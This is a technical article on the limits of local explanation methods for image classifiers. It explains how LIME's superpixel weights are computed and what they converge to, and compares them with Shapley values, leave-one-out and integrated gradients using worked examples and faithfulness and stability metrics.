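# Representational limits of local explanations for image classifiers

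## How is a single image classification explained?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and outputs a score for every label on a fixed list. The picture is represented as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel if it is greyscale and three (red, green and blue) if it is in colour. The scores are usually probabilities, and the label with the highest score is the classification. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) report in *Why Should I Trust You?* that Google's Inception network classified one photograph as "electric guitar" with probability 0.32, "acoustic guitar" with 0.24 and "Labrador" with 0.21.

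A local explanation is an account of why a classifier produced its output for one particular input. It need not hold for other images, because a feature that matters for one photograph may be irrelevant for most others. Ribeiro and colleagues showed how such an explanation can be useful by training a classifier to separate wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier labelled new animals by whether there was snow in the background, regardless of their colour or pose. A test on photographs chosen in the same way would not expose the fault, but an explanation that marks the snow would.

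Some explanation methods need access to the classifier's internals, such as its gradients or layer activations. Model-agnostic methods need only to send in images and read the scores, so the same method works for a neural network, a random forest or a commercial service with hidden workings. Such a method has no information about the classifier beyond its scores on those images, so the choice of images matters a great deal. Below, $x$ is the image to explain and $f(x)$ is the classifier's score for one label. To explain a second label, one repeats the procedure with that label's score.

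### LIME, step by step

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, and Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, still count it among the most prominent model-agnostic approaches. For images it masks parts of the picture at random and fits a simple model to the classifier's answers. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, set out the standard implementation in full:

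1. **Segment.** LIME cuts the image into $d$ superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels. The default algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels that lie close together in both colour and position. One of their example photographs yields 72 superpixels.
2. **Draw on/off vectors.** For each of $n$ samples (1,000 by default) LIME flips a fair coin for every superpixel. The result is a vector $z_i$ of ones and zeros, where 1 means that the superpixel stays and 0 means that it goes.
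3. **Build the masked images.** A superpixel that goes still has to contain some pixel values. These come from a replacement image $\bar{x}$, which by default holds the mean colour of each superpixel; the user can choose a fixed colour such as black instead. Pixel $u$ in superpixel $j$ of the new image has the value $x_{i,u} = z_{i,j}\,x_u + (1 - z_{i,j})\,\bar{x}_u$.
4. **Query.** The classifier scores each masked image: $y_i = f(x_i)$.
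5. **Weight by closeness.** Samples that keep more of the original count for more. The weight is $\pi_i = \exp\left(-d_{\cos}(\mathbf{1}, z_i)^2 / 2\nu^2\right)$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector with every superpixel on, $d_{\cos}$ is the cosine distance and the bandwidth $\nu$ is 0.25.
6. **Fit a linear model.** LIME looks for the function $g(z) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_j$ that comes closest to the scores. It minimises $\sum_i \pi_i (y_i - g(z_i))^2$ plus a small penalty on large coefficients (ridge regression).
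7. **Show the top regions.** The user sees the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five of them.

The fitted function $g$ is the surrogate model, a simple approximation of the classifier near one input. Its coefficient $\beta_j$ is roughly the amount by which the score rises when superpixel $j$ is visible rather than hidden, with every other superpixel shown or hidden at random with equal probability. A negative coefficient marks a region that tends to lower the label's score when visible, and the implementation can show such regions in a second colour.

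The default bandwidth gives a weight of about 0.98 to an image that has lost a tenth of its superpixels, 0.50 to one that has lost half, and 0.02 to one that has lost nine tenths. But lightly masked images are rare, because a fair coin flip decides whether each superpixel is masked. With 72 superpixels, more than 99% of the samples lose between 24 and 48 of them, so the surrogate model learns almost entirely from images in which a third to two thirds of the regions are flat patches of colour.

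The procedure in the original paper was slightly different. Ribeiro and colleagues randomly chose how many superpixels to leave visible, and then which ones, which gives more images with few superpixels hidden. They also limited the surrogate to a small number of superpixels (ten in the guitar example) before fitting the weights. Two programs called LIME can therefore give different explanations for the same image.

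*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP, which keeps the regression on on/off vectors but drops the penalty and replaces the closeness weight with $\pi(z) = (d-1) / \left[\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)\right]$, where $|z|$ is the number of visible regions. The coefficients estimate Shapley values, which divide a total among its contributors according to a rule from game theory. Together with a baseline, they add up to the classifier's score for the unmasked image.

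### Generated images and real examples

A photograph with half of its patches greyed out is unlike any image in the classifier's training data. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) make this objection to LIME in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, and they give the classifier complete, generated images instead. They generate these images with an autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. The networks are trained together to make the rebuilt image resemble the original. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, they compressed 784 pixel values into four numbers.

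The latent space is the set of all possible codes. It is like a map on which each point stands for a drawing and neighbouring points stand for similar drawings. Latent interpolation follows a straight line between two points, such as a handwritten nine and a four, and uses the decoder to draw the digit at regular steps along the way. The codes on this line are $z_t = (1-t)\,z_{\text{nine}} + t\,z_{\text{four}}$ for $t$ between 0 and 1, where $z$ is now a latent code, no longer an on/off vector. In the resulting drawings, the nine gradually loses the top of its loop until it becomes a four. If the classifier scores each drawing, the series also shows where the label changes. In the examples from ABELE, the method of Guidotti and colleagues, the classifier still labelled digits "nine" when they already looked much like fours, as long as the top of the loop stayed closed.

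An exemplar is an image that resembles the one being explained and gets the same label, while a counter-exemplar resembles it but gets a different label. A counterfactual image is an altered version of the original that the classifier labels differently, such as the first "four" on the walk.

Exemplars and counter-exemplars can also be real photographs, retrieved from a dataset rather than generated. Guidotti and colleagues compare their own method with two selectors of this kind. One picks prototypes, which are typical of the data, and "criticisms", which are images that the prototypes represent badly. Guidotti and colleagues point out that neither selector is linked to the classifier. Both summarise a dataset and would choose the same images whichever classifier had labelled it. Retrieved images begin to explain a classification only when something connects them to the classifier, such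 as the labels it gives them or a similarity measure taken from its internal layers.

### Measuring faithfulness

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) takes faithfulness to be the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. There are many ways to quantify faithfulness.

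The narrowest is local fidelity, which compares the surrogate model with the classifier on the samples around the input. For a surrogate that predicts scores, the usual figure is the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - g(z_i))^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the classifier's scores. A value of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every score, and 0 means that it does no better than guessing the mean each time. For a surrogate that predicts labels, such as the decision tree in ABELE, the figure is accuracy: the share of samples on which surrogate and classifier give the same label.

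$R^2$ and accuracy measure a surrogate's fit only on the samples used to compute them. A surrogate can closely fit the classifier's scores on a thousand half-masked images and still poorly predict its behaviour on natural ones. When the scores hardly vary, the denominator of $R^2$ is small, so even tiny errors lower it a lot. Accuracy, by contrast, can be high when the labels hardly vary. If 95% of the samples get the same label, a surrogate that always predicts that label has an accuracy of 0.95 even though it explains nothing.

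Insertion and deletion leave the surrogate aside and test the ranking of regions on the classifier itself. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced them in their present form. For deletion, one removes pixels from the image in order of importance, most important first, and records the score after each step. For insertion, one starts from an image without detail and restores pixels in the same order. Each test produces a curve, and the result is the area under it:

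$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 f(x^{-q})\,dq, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 f(x^{+q})\,dq.$$

Here $x^{-q}$ is the image without its top-ranked fraction $q$ of pixels, and $x^{+q}$ is the blank or blurred image with that fraction restored. A good ranking gives a low deletion area, because the score drops early, and a high insertion area. On ImageNet photographs with the ResNet50 network, Petsiuk and colleagues measured a deletion area of 0.122 and an insertion area of 0.694 for LIME. For their own method, which averages random masks, they measured 0.108 and 0.727.

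Both areas depend only on the order of the weights, not on their size. A more serious problem is that every step creates an artificial image. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may label an oval patch restored on a plain canvas "balloon". They therefore started insertion from a blurred copy of the image, and noted that this raises the scores of all methods. As a result, insertion scores from papers that use different starting images are not comparable.

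The choice of replacement can even hide the difference between explanation methods and a random order. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran deletion on a classifier for breast MRI scans. When they blacked out patches, a random order scored 0.355, almost the same as the six explanation methods, which scored between 0.346 and 0.358. When they instead removed the patches inside the network's own computation, a random order scored 0.512 and the methods scored between 0.336 and 0.417. They used only one dataset and a classifier with 57% accuracy, but the two tests used the same classifier and explanations and differed only in how patches were removed.

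*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026), which applies $R^2$, insertion and deletion to LIME, notes that the curves do not test whether the regions mean anything to a human reader. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that an altered image may reach the same score as the original by a different route through the network, which the curves do not detect.

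Insertion and deletion can also favor different explanations. Take an image of four regions (neck of a guitar, body of a guitar, wall, floor) and a classifier that gives "guitar" a score of 1 if the neck or the body is visible and 0 otherwise. Explanation A ranks the regions neck, wall, floor, body; explanation B ranks them wall, neck, body, floor. A does better on insertion, with an area of 0.875 against 0.625, because the neck alone is enough for the label. The deletion areas are also 0.875 for A and 0.625 for B, but lower is better on deletion, so B does better because it removes both parts of the guitar sooner. Shanklin and colleagues prove the same kind of reversal for three published criteria. They trace such disagreements to choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open, including whether an explanation is taken to mean that a region is enough for the label or that the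 label depends on it.

### Measuring stability

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same image can disagree. Run-to-run stability is the agreement between them. Telnoff and colleagues measure it with Spearman's rank correlation. If $r_j$ is the difference between the ranks of superpixel $j$ in two runs, and there are no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_j r_j^2}{d\,(d^2 - 1)}.$$

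The rank correlation between two runs is 1 when their rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated, and it is averaged over all pairs of runs. Because it weights every superpixel equally, two runs may agree on the five regions that the user sees and still correlate poorly, since the order of sixty unimportant regions is mostly noise. A high correlation also does not imply faithfulness to the classifier. A method that ranked regions from left to right, without querying the classifier, would score 1.

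Input stability concerns small changes in the image. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz estimate, the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

$$L(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|e(x) - e(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}.$$

Here $e(x)$ is the explanation, a list of importance values, and $\epsilon$ sets how far from $x$ the search may go. Low values of the measure mean stable explanations. In one of their tests, two photographs of a bull mastiff looked the same and got almost the same score (0.7308 and 0.7307), yet a gradient-based method gave clearly different maps for them.

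Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola note that $L$ has no ideal value, and they use it only to compare methods. Multiplying all importance values by ten also multiplies $L$ by ten, so the methods need a common scale. The search for the maximum is limited to 40 evaluations per image for LIME and 200 for the faster methods, so the result is a lower bound. For LIME, the estimate also includes run-to-run noise: if each run draws fresh samples, the numerator stays above zero however close $x'$ comes to $x$, and the ratio can grow without limit. An explanation that never changes gets 0, the lowest possible value, even if the classifier is erratic around $x$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave open whether an explanation should be steady in that case. Someone debugging the classifier would want to see the erratic behaviour, while someone who wants to learn about the objects in the picture would rather have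 it filtered out.

Before any of these measures can be applied, someone has to decide what claim the explanation expresses. A weight on a patch, a digit that changes shape and a photograph from the archive express different kinds of claims. What statements about a classifier can each kind of explanation be used to make?

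## What does the weight on a superpixel measure?

LIME gives each superpixel a regression coefficient, whose meaning depends on which images were used in the regression and how they were weighted. Garreau and Mardaoui derived the value this coefficient converges to, first for any classifier and then for two kinds so simple that the right explanation is hardly in dispute: a weighted sum of pixel values, and a detector that responds when a fixed set of pixels is bright. They reasoned that a method should make sense on such cases before anyone applies it to a deep network.

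### How local the samples are

When $s$ of the $d$ regions are off, the cosine distance in the closeness weight is $1-\sqrt{1-s/d}$, and the weight becomes

$$\pi = \exp\left(\frac{-\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

A typical sample is missing half of its regions. Its distance is then 0.293 and, at the default bandwidth, the exponent is $-0.0858/0.125 = -0.69$, which gives the weight of 0.50. In a picture of 72 regions, nearly all samples have weights between 0.24 and 0.76. The closeness weight tilts the average a little toward fuller images, but it applies only to images that LIME drew, and the chance that a sample of a 72-region picture is missing seven regions or fewer is below one in a trillion.

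The formula depends only on the number of hidden regions. A sliver of background and the whole sky each count as one region, regardless of how much hiding them changes the picture.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, measured the distance in pixel values instead. On ImageNet photographs, the distance between LIME's samples and the original image was about 0.7 times the image's norm. Blacking out half of a picture gives roughly the same distance, since $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. Filling the masked patches with mean colour rather than black keeps the samples closer to the original. Tan and colleagues also point out that the samples all lie to one side of the image, because masking always moves a region toward its replacement value. If masking turns a grey patch black, no sample shows the patch in white, so the fitted weight carries no information about how the classifier would score a brighter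 patch.

Papers on LIME differ in the closeness weight they assume. In *GLIME*, Tan and colleagues use the squared length of the difference between the on/off vectors, whereas Garreau and Mardaoui use the squared cosine distance. With 20 regions, half of them hidden, the *GLIME* formula gives a weight of about $10^{-70}$, so only almost intact images would count, while the cosine formula gives 0.50. The conclusion in *GLIME* that most of LIME's samples have practically no weight holds for its own formula but does not carry over to the cosine version.

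### The limit explanation

As the number of samples grows, the fitted weights converge to fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the image, its segmentation and the settings. Garreau and Mardaoui prove this for any classifier with bounded scores when the fit has no ridge penalty. They argue that the penalty matters little at default settings, because the squared-error term grows with the number of samples, which is 1,000, while the penalty grows only with the number of regions, which is around 100.

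Let $\tilde{x}$ be a randomly masked image, $z$ its on/off vector and $\pi$ its closeness weight, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over all coin flips. The limit explanation is

$$\beta_j = \frac{1}{c_d}\left[\sigma_1\,\mathbb{E}[\pi f(\tilde{x})] + \sigma_2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j f(\tilde{x})] + \sigma_3 \sum_{k \neq j} \mathbb{E}[\pi z_k f(\tilde{x})]\right].$$

The constants $c_d$, $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$ depend only on the number of regions and the bandwidth. The classifier affects the weight on region $j$ through its average scores over all masked images, over those that show region $j$, and over those that show each of the other regions.

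Since every term is an average of scores, the explanation is linear in the classifier. If a score is the sum of two functions, its weights are the sums of their weights, apart from sampling noise and the slight effect of the penalty. The explanation of an average of five networks is therefore the average of their five explanations, if all use the same superpixels. When the scores are probabilities, linearity also makes each region's weights sum to zero across all labels, because the probabilities add up to 1 for every image, masked or not, and a constant function gets a weight of zero on every region. A region with a positive weight for "electric guitar" must therefore have a negative weight for some other label, even if nothing in it looks like evidence against that label.

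The general formula is hard to read, but it becomes simple when the bandwidth is very large. All samples then count equally ($\pi = 1$), and the constants approach $c_d = 1/4$, $\sigma_1 = -1/2$, $\sigma_2 = 1$ and $\sigma_3 = 0$. Because region $j$ is on in half of the samples, $\mathbb{E}[z_j f(\tilde{x})]$ is half the average score of the images that show it, and what remains is

$$\beta_j = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[f(\tilde{x}) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(\tilde{x})]\right).$$

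The weight on region $j$ is the mean score of the images that show the region minus the mean score of those that hide it. This is because the weight is twice the difference between the first mean and the overall mean, and the overall mean lies midway between the two.

One can also write this as an average over every possible set $S$ of other regions:

$$\beta_j = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \not\ni j} \left[f(S \cup \{j\}) - f(S)\right],$$

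where $f(S)$ is the score of the image that shows only the regions in $S$. In the theory of voting this quantity is called the Banzhaf value, and for a yes-or-no vote it is the share of coalitions whose result one member can change by joining. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) contains a short proof that an unweighted least-squares fit gives exactly these values.

LIME's results at its default bandwidth are close to those in the infinite-bandwidth limit. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, compared the two numerically for 10, 15, 20 and 25 features and found almost no difference. They assumed a somewhat wider kernel than Garreau and Mardaoui, which gives a half-masked image a weight of 0.71. They also find that LIME turns into leave-one-out as the bandwidth shrinks toward zero. Leave-one-out hides a single region of the intact image and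 records the drop in the score. They give an argument and numerical checks for this second limit, but no proof.

The two limits can give the same region very different weights. In the guitar picture with four regions, the score is 1 if the neck or the body is visible. Images that show the neck always score 1, while images that hide it score 1 half of the time, when the body is visible, so the neck's weight in the large-bandwidth limit is 0.5. Leave-one-out gives the neck a weight of 0, because the body is still visible when only the neck is hidden. Leave-one-out measures the effect of a small change to the original photograph, which is what the word "local" suggests, whereas LIME with its default settings measures the neck's average effect when the other regions are hidden at random.

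### A weighted sum of pixels

Suppose that the score is $f(x) = \sum_u \lambda_u x_u$, with one coefficient $\lambda_u$ for every pixel. Let $J_j$ be the set of pixels in region $j$. In a masked image, pixel $u$ of that region has the value $\bar{x}_u + z_j (x_u - \bar{x}_u)$, and putting this into the sum gives

$$f(\tilde{x}) = \sum_u \lambda_u \bar{x}_u + \sum_j z_j \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u (x_u - \bar{x}_u).$$

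The score is now a linear function of the on/off vector, which is the very form that LIME fits. The regression recovers it exactly, however it weights the samples:

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u (x_u - \bar{x}_u).$$

This is Garreau and Mardaoui's result for linear models, and it does not depend on the bandwidth. The intercept is $f(\bar{x})$, the score of the image with every superpixel replaced. The intercept and weights add up to $f(x)$, so the surrogate model is exact at the image it explains.

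The result is reassuring, but the weight depends on the replacement as much as on the image. For a region of 100 pixels, each with a brightness of 0.8 and a coefficient of 0.01, the weight is 0.8 if the replacement is black, 0.3 if it is a mid-grey of 0.5, and $-0.2$ if it is white. All three weights are correct, because each measures how much the score changes when the region takes the place of that particular replacement. A weight reported without its replacement therefore only partly specifies the change it measures.

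The default replacement, the mean colour of the region, has a peculiar effect here. The differences $x_u - \bar{x}_u$ within a region then add up to zero. If the coefficient is the same for every pixel of the region, so is the weight. More generally, one can subtract the region's average coefficient $\bar{\lambda}_j$ without changing the result:

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} (\lambda_u - \bar{\lambda}_j)(x_u - \bar{x}_u).$$

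For a linear classifier, LIME with the mean colour therefore measures how well the pattern of light and dark inside a region matches the pattern of the coefficients, and the region's overall brightness contributes nothing. In the extreme case, the classifier's score is the average brightness of the picture. Replacing regions with their means doesn't change that average, so all thousand masked images get the same score and every weight is zero, even though the classifier uses every pixel.

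### Regions that masking leaves unchanged

If a region is identical to its replacement, so that $x_u = \bar{x}_u$ for all of its pixels, the linear formula gives it a weight of zero whatever the coefficients are. Garreau and Mardaoui demonstrated this on a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset. They built a linear function whose coefficients grow toward the lower right corner and ran LIME five times with black as the replacement. One region in the part with large coefficients was entirely black background. LIME gave it a weight of zero, matching the formula, and the weights of the other regions matched too.

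The argument also holds for non-linear classifiers. When region $j$ equals its replacement, switching $z_j$ between 0 and 1 with the other regions fixed leaves the image unchanged, so any classifier gives the same score. The average score with the region on therefore equals the average with it off, and the large-bandwidth weight is zero. At a finite bandwidth, the closeness weight makes the on/off values of different regions slightly dependent on one another, so the region can get a small nonzero weight if the classifier is non-linear. This weight comes from the other regions and does not reflect how the classifier uses region $j$.

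A zero weight can therefore mean either that the classifier does not use the region or that masking left the region unchanged, and the weight alone does not show which. The second case is common with handwritten digits. The gap at the top often distinguishes a four from a nine, and that gap is black. If the replacement color is also black, a region wholly inside the gap gets a weight of zero even when the classifier relies on that region to distinguish the two digits.

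By default, LIME masks a superpixel by replacing its pixels with their mean colour. In photographs, the pixels of a superpixel are already similar, and the more uniform the region is, the less masking changes it. An even blue sky remains an even blue sky in every sample, so LIME could give it almost no weight even if the classifier relies on it to recognise aeroplanes. Masking a strongly textured region removes the texture, so its weight can be further from zero.

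### A shape that spans several regions

The shape detector is a deliberately crude classifier defined by a fixed set of pixels, the shape, and a brightness threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1. It scores an image 1 if every pixel of the shape is brighter than $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the image contains the shape, the shape touches $p$ regions, and regions that are off are replaced with black. A masked image then scores 1 only if all $p$ regions are on.

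The large-bandwidth weights follow in two lines. The chance that all $p$ regions are on is $2^{-p}$, and this is the average score. Given that one of them is on already, the chance for the remaining $p-1$ is $2^{-(p-1)}$. Each of the $p$ regions therefore gets

$$\beta_j = 2\left(2^{-(p-1)} - 2^{-p}\right) = 2^{1-p},$$

and every region that the shape does not touch gets zero. A shape inside a single region gives that region a weight of 1, which is as good an explanation as one could ask for. When the shape crosses into a second region, the weight of the first drops to one half. This happens even if only a tiny part of the shape lies on the other side of the boundary. Garreau and Mardaoui checked the formula on an MNIST digit with $\tau = 0.5$, running the standard program five times with 1,000 samples, and the fitted weights agreed with the predictions.

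They describe the importance as evenly divided among the regions that contain the shape, but when there are three or more such regions, the equal weights no longer add up to the total importance. The table compares LIME's weights in the large-bandwidth limit with Shapley values and leave-one-out for the same detector and image.

| Regions touched by the shape | LIME, weight of each | LIME, total | Surrogate's score for the intact image | Shapley, total | Leave-one-out, total |
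|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |

These are limit values, but the decline is nearly the same for an image of 72 regions at the default bandwidth. The exact formula then gives totals of about 0.78 for three regions and 0.023 for ten.

The Shapley total stays at 1, the score of the full image minus that of the blank one, a property Lin and colleagues list as efficiency. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that region is added, with the regions added in random order. The detector's score jumps from 0 to 1 when the last of the $p$ regions is added, and each region is equally likely to be last, so each gets $1/p$. Leave-one-out gives each region 1, because hiding any of them destroys the shape. All three methods query the classifier on images from the same family, but they differ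 in how much each image counts. For a shape in ten regions, this difference alone moves the total from 0.02 to 10.

LIME's tiny weights are correct for pictures with half of their regions missing, where showing one more piece of a ten-piece shape almost never completes it. About one in 1,000 random samples shows all ten pieces. But the weights are misleading if read as describing the photograph itself. The fourth column shows the gap between the classifier and the surrogate model on the intact image. The classifier gives it a score of 1, while the surrogate predicts 0.01.

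LIME can get the ranking of regions wrong, as well as the sizes of their effects. Suppose the score is 0.9 times a detector for a shape in ten regions plus 0.1 times a detector for a shape in one other region. On the full picture, the large shape accounts for nine tenths of the score, and hiding any one of its regions lowers the score by 0.9. By linearity, in the large-bandwidth limit LIME gives each of these regions a weight of $0.9 \times 2^{-9}$, or about 0.0018, and gives the single region 0.1, more than fifty times as much. The Shapley values are 0.09 for each region of the large shape and 0.1 for the single region. Someone looking at the LIME picture would conclude that the classifier relies on the small shape.

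When masked regions are replaced with their mean colour instead of black, only regions whose mean colour is darker than the threshold matter, so $p$ in the formula is the number of these regions. If the shape fills a uniformly bright region, the mean colour is just as bright, so the detector still responds after masking and the region gets no weight. If this holds for every region of the shape, the score is 1 for every sample and all weights are zero. If one pixel of the shape is too dark, the detector does not respond to the original image, but replacing the region with its mean colour may lift that pixel above the threshold. The region then gets a negative weight, because hiding it helps to complete the shape.

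### The link to integrated gradients

Real networks are neither weighted sums nor shape detectors. Many of them are smooth, though, and one can approximate a smooth function by a linear one and apply the linear formula to the approximation. The obvious candidate is the gradient at the image, which records how fast the score changes with each pixel. Garreau and Mardaoui reject it for two reasons. The score is usually far from linear between the original and the fully replaced picture, and the gradient can shrink to almost nothing when a network is very confident. They use the average gradient along a straight line from the image to its replacement instead:

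$$g_u = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left((1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\bar{x}\right)}{\partial x_u}\, d\alpha, \qquad \beta_j \approx \sum_{u \in J_j} (x_u - \bar{x}_u)\, g_u.$$

The terms of the second sum were already known as integrated gradients, an explanation method that needs the network's derivatives and assigns a value to every pixel. For a smooth classifier, LIME's weight on a region should therefore resemble the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels.

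To test this, Garreau and Mardaoui took 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten categories, and 1,000 larger photographs from the 2017 ImageNet challenge. For each image, they compared the five regions with the highest weights under each method. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of regions in both lists divided by the number in at least one. For an image with 60 regions, about the average in their data, chance alone would give an index of 0.05.

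On CIFAR-10, the overlap index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and fell to 0.81, 0.75 and 0.71 for networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers. On the larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3. Two lists of five regions have an index of 0.25 if they share two regions and 0.43 if they share three, so the methods' lists for InceptionV3 typically shared two or three. The regions that differed were often close to each other.

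The near-perfect figure comes from a network that classified only 35% of the images correctly, and the agreement weakens as the networks become more like those people actually use. The agreement also concerns only which regions rank highest, and Garreau and Mardaoui report that the values themselves are quite different. One possible reason, suggested by the shape detector, is that integrated gradients, like Shapley values, sum to the difference in score between the image and its replacement, while LIME's weights need not. The comparison does not establish that either explanation is good, and Garreau and Mardaoui did not evaluate the gradient version as a separate method. It would take less computation, with 20 gradient computations instead of 1,000 queries, but it requires access to the model, which LIME does not.

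For some classifiers, LIME's weights do not correspond to integrated gradients at all. The score of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, changes only in jumps when a pixel crosses a threshold. Between the jumps its gradient is zero, so the integrated gradients are zero for every region of every image. LIME still returns nonzero weights because it compares scores on either side of the jumps. The same happens with the shape detector. When a shape lies inside one region, LIME gives that region a weight of 1, but its integrated gradients are zero.

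## What can one weight per region not express?

Two separate restrictions limit what LIME's weights can express. LIME queries the classifier only on masked copies of one image, so even a more flexible formula fitted to those copies would contain no information about other images. LIME also describes the scores with a formula that adds a fixed amount for each visible region. Such a sum cannot represent interactions between regions, even when fitted to a richer set of images.

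### The images that masking can produce

A picture with $d$ regions, each on or off, has at most $2^d$ masked copies, which is about a million for 20 regions and $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ for 72. The number of different images can be much smaller, because a region that is identical to its replacement looks the same on and off. If 12 of the 20 regions of a handwritten digit are entirely black and the replacement is black, only $2^8 = 256$ different images remain.

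The composition of this set matters more than its size, since every method covers only a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{1888}$ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. In a masked copy, each pixel has either its original value or its replacement value, and it switches together with the rest of its region. With black replacement, the ink in any copy of a white-on-black digit is part of the ink in the original, so no copy shows the digit rotated, or with a thicker stroke or a longer tail. Likewise, no masked copy of a photograph of a red car shows the same car in green.

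LIME therefore gives two classifiers the same explanation whenever they have the same scores on all $2^d$ masked copies of an image, even if they behave differently on other images. For example, one digit classifier might work at any angle while another fails when a digit tilts by five degrees. If both give the same scores to the masked copies of an upright nine, LIME assigns the same weights to the nine's regions for both.

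When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they acknowledged this limit with the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain its predictions. If the score is the share of brownish pixels and masked regions turn grey, the score is a sum over regions. Each region's weight is then its share of the picture's area, so the largest regions rank highest. If masked regions take on their mean colour instead, they stay brownish, so every sample scores 1 and all weights are zero. Neither result would help a user identify the picture's tone as the reason for the label.

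Even a correct weight gives only the location of an effect. Suppose a region contains a bright red disc, and one classifier responds to red, another to round outlines and a third to brightness. Turning the region black removes all three properties, so each classifier's score falls from 1 to 0 and the region gets a weight of 1 in all three cases.

Masking with black replacement can test the effect of removing ink but not of adding it. For example, erasing the top of a handwritten nine's loop leaves strokes that look like an open-topped four. If one region covers that ink, masking it lowers the score for "nine". The region gets a positive weight, and a user can correctly conclude that the classifier relies on ink there. In an image of a four, the gap at the top is already black, so masking it changes nothing and the gap gets a weight of zero.

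White replacement has the opposite problem. It fills the gap, so the score for "four" can drop, but a region that consists entirely of white ink now stays the same in every sample. White replacement is also a clumsy way to close a loop, because it paints the whole region white where a pen would draw a thin line. Each region has only one alternative state, and for a digit one would like to try at least two. (ABELE avoids the choice by having a decoder redraw the whole digit.)

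### Editing a region by hand

Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) object in *LIMEcraft* that most explanation methods mark the important area without examining which of its properties matter. Their tool lets a user outline an object by hand or upload an outline. The user can then change the object's red, green and blue values, or resize, rotate, move or delete it. An inpainting algorithm fills the hole left by a moved or deleted piece. The classifier scores the edited picture, and a table compares the new probabilities with the old ones. A user could, for example, move a piece of ink into the gap of a four and see whether the label changes.

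The demonstration used a photograph of a melanocytic nevus, an ordinary mole. The classifier, a MobileNet network, sorts skin lesions into seven classes with 64.6% accuracy. It gave the correct class a probability of 54.79% for the original photograph.

- When they changed the colour of the lesion, the top label became a benign keratosis-like lesion, with 99.80%.
- When they enlarged the lesion, the probability of a mole fell by only 8.5 points, but melanoma became the top label with 52.86%.
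- When they removed the hairs from the picture, the probability of a mole fell to 33.54%, and melanoma again came out on top.

A positive weight on the lesion is consistent with all of these results, but we could not have predicted any of them from it. The edits show that colour strongly affects the classifier's output and that enlarging the lesion raises its melanoma score.

The evidence on position and rotation is weaker. The tool can test them separately, but in the demonstration Hryniewska and colleagues moved the lesion by ten pixels, rotated it by 180 degrees and changed the patient's skin colour in a single edit. The prediction changed considerably, which they call disturbing and suggest may mean the classifier is biased, but it is unclear which of the three changes was responsible.

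LIMEcraft only partly solves this problem. Its information about colour and size comes from the table of probabilities. The tool also runs LIME again on the edited picture, but this still gives a single weight per region. Each edit tests one value of one property, chosen by the user, so a property that nobody suspects goes untested. Hryniewska and colleagues raise the related concern that someone who overlooks a lesion will not mark it. They also leave a specialist to judge whether an edit should have changed the label, since the colour and border of a lesion are medically relevant while its angle presumably is not.

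In their study, 20 participants used the tool on five everyday photographs. The feature they appreciated most was being able to draw their own superpixels. They disagreed on whether the image edits made it easier to find a model's weaknesses, and those with more experience of AI and LIME rated the edits lower on this.

### Which way to change a region

A positive weight does not necessarily mean that more of what is in the region will raise the score, though people often read it that way. Suppose a region has a uniform brightness of 0.5, LIME replaces it with black, and the score depends only on the brightness of this region. LIME then has only two values of the score to use, at 0.5 and at 0, and the weight is the difference between them. The table lists four classifiers, whose scores follow straight lines between the values shown.

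| Classifier | Score at 0 (black) | at 0.4 | at 0.5 (original) | at 0.6 | LIME weight | Effect of brightening slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | score rises |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | score falls |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
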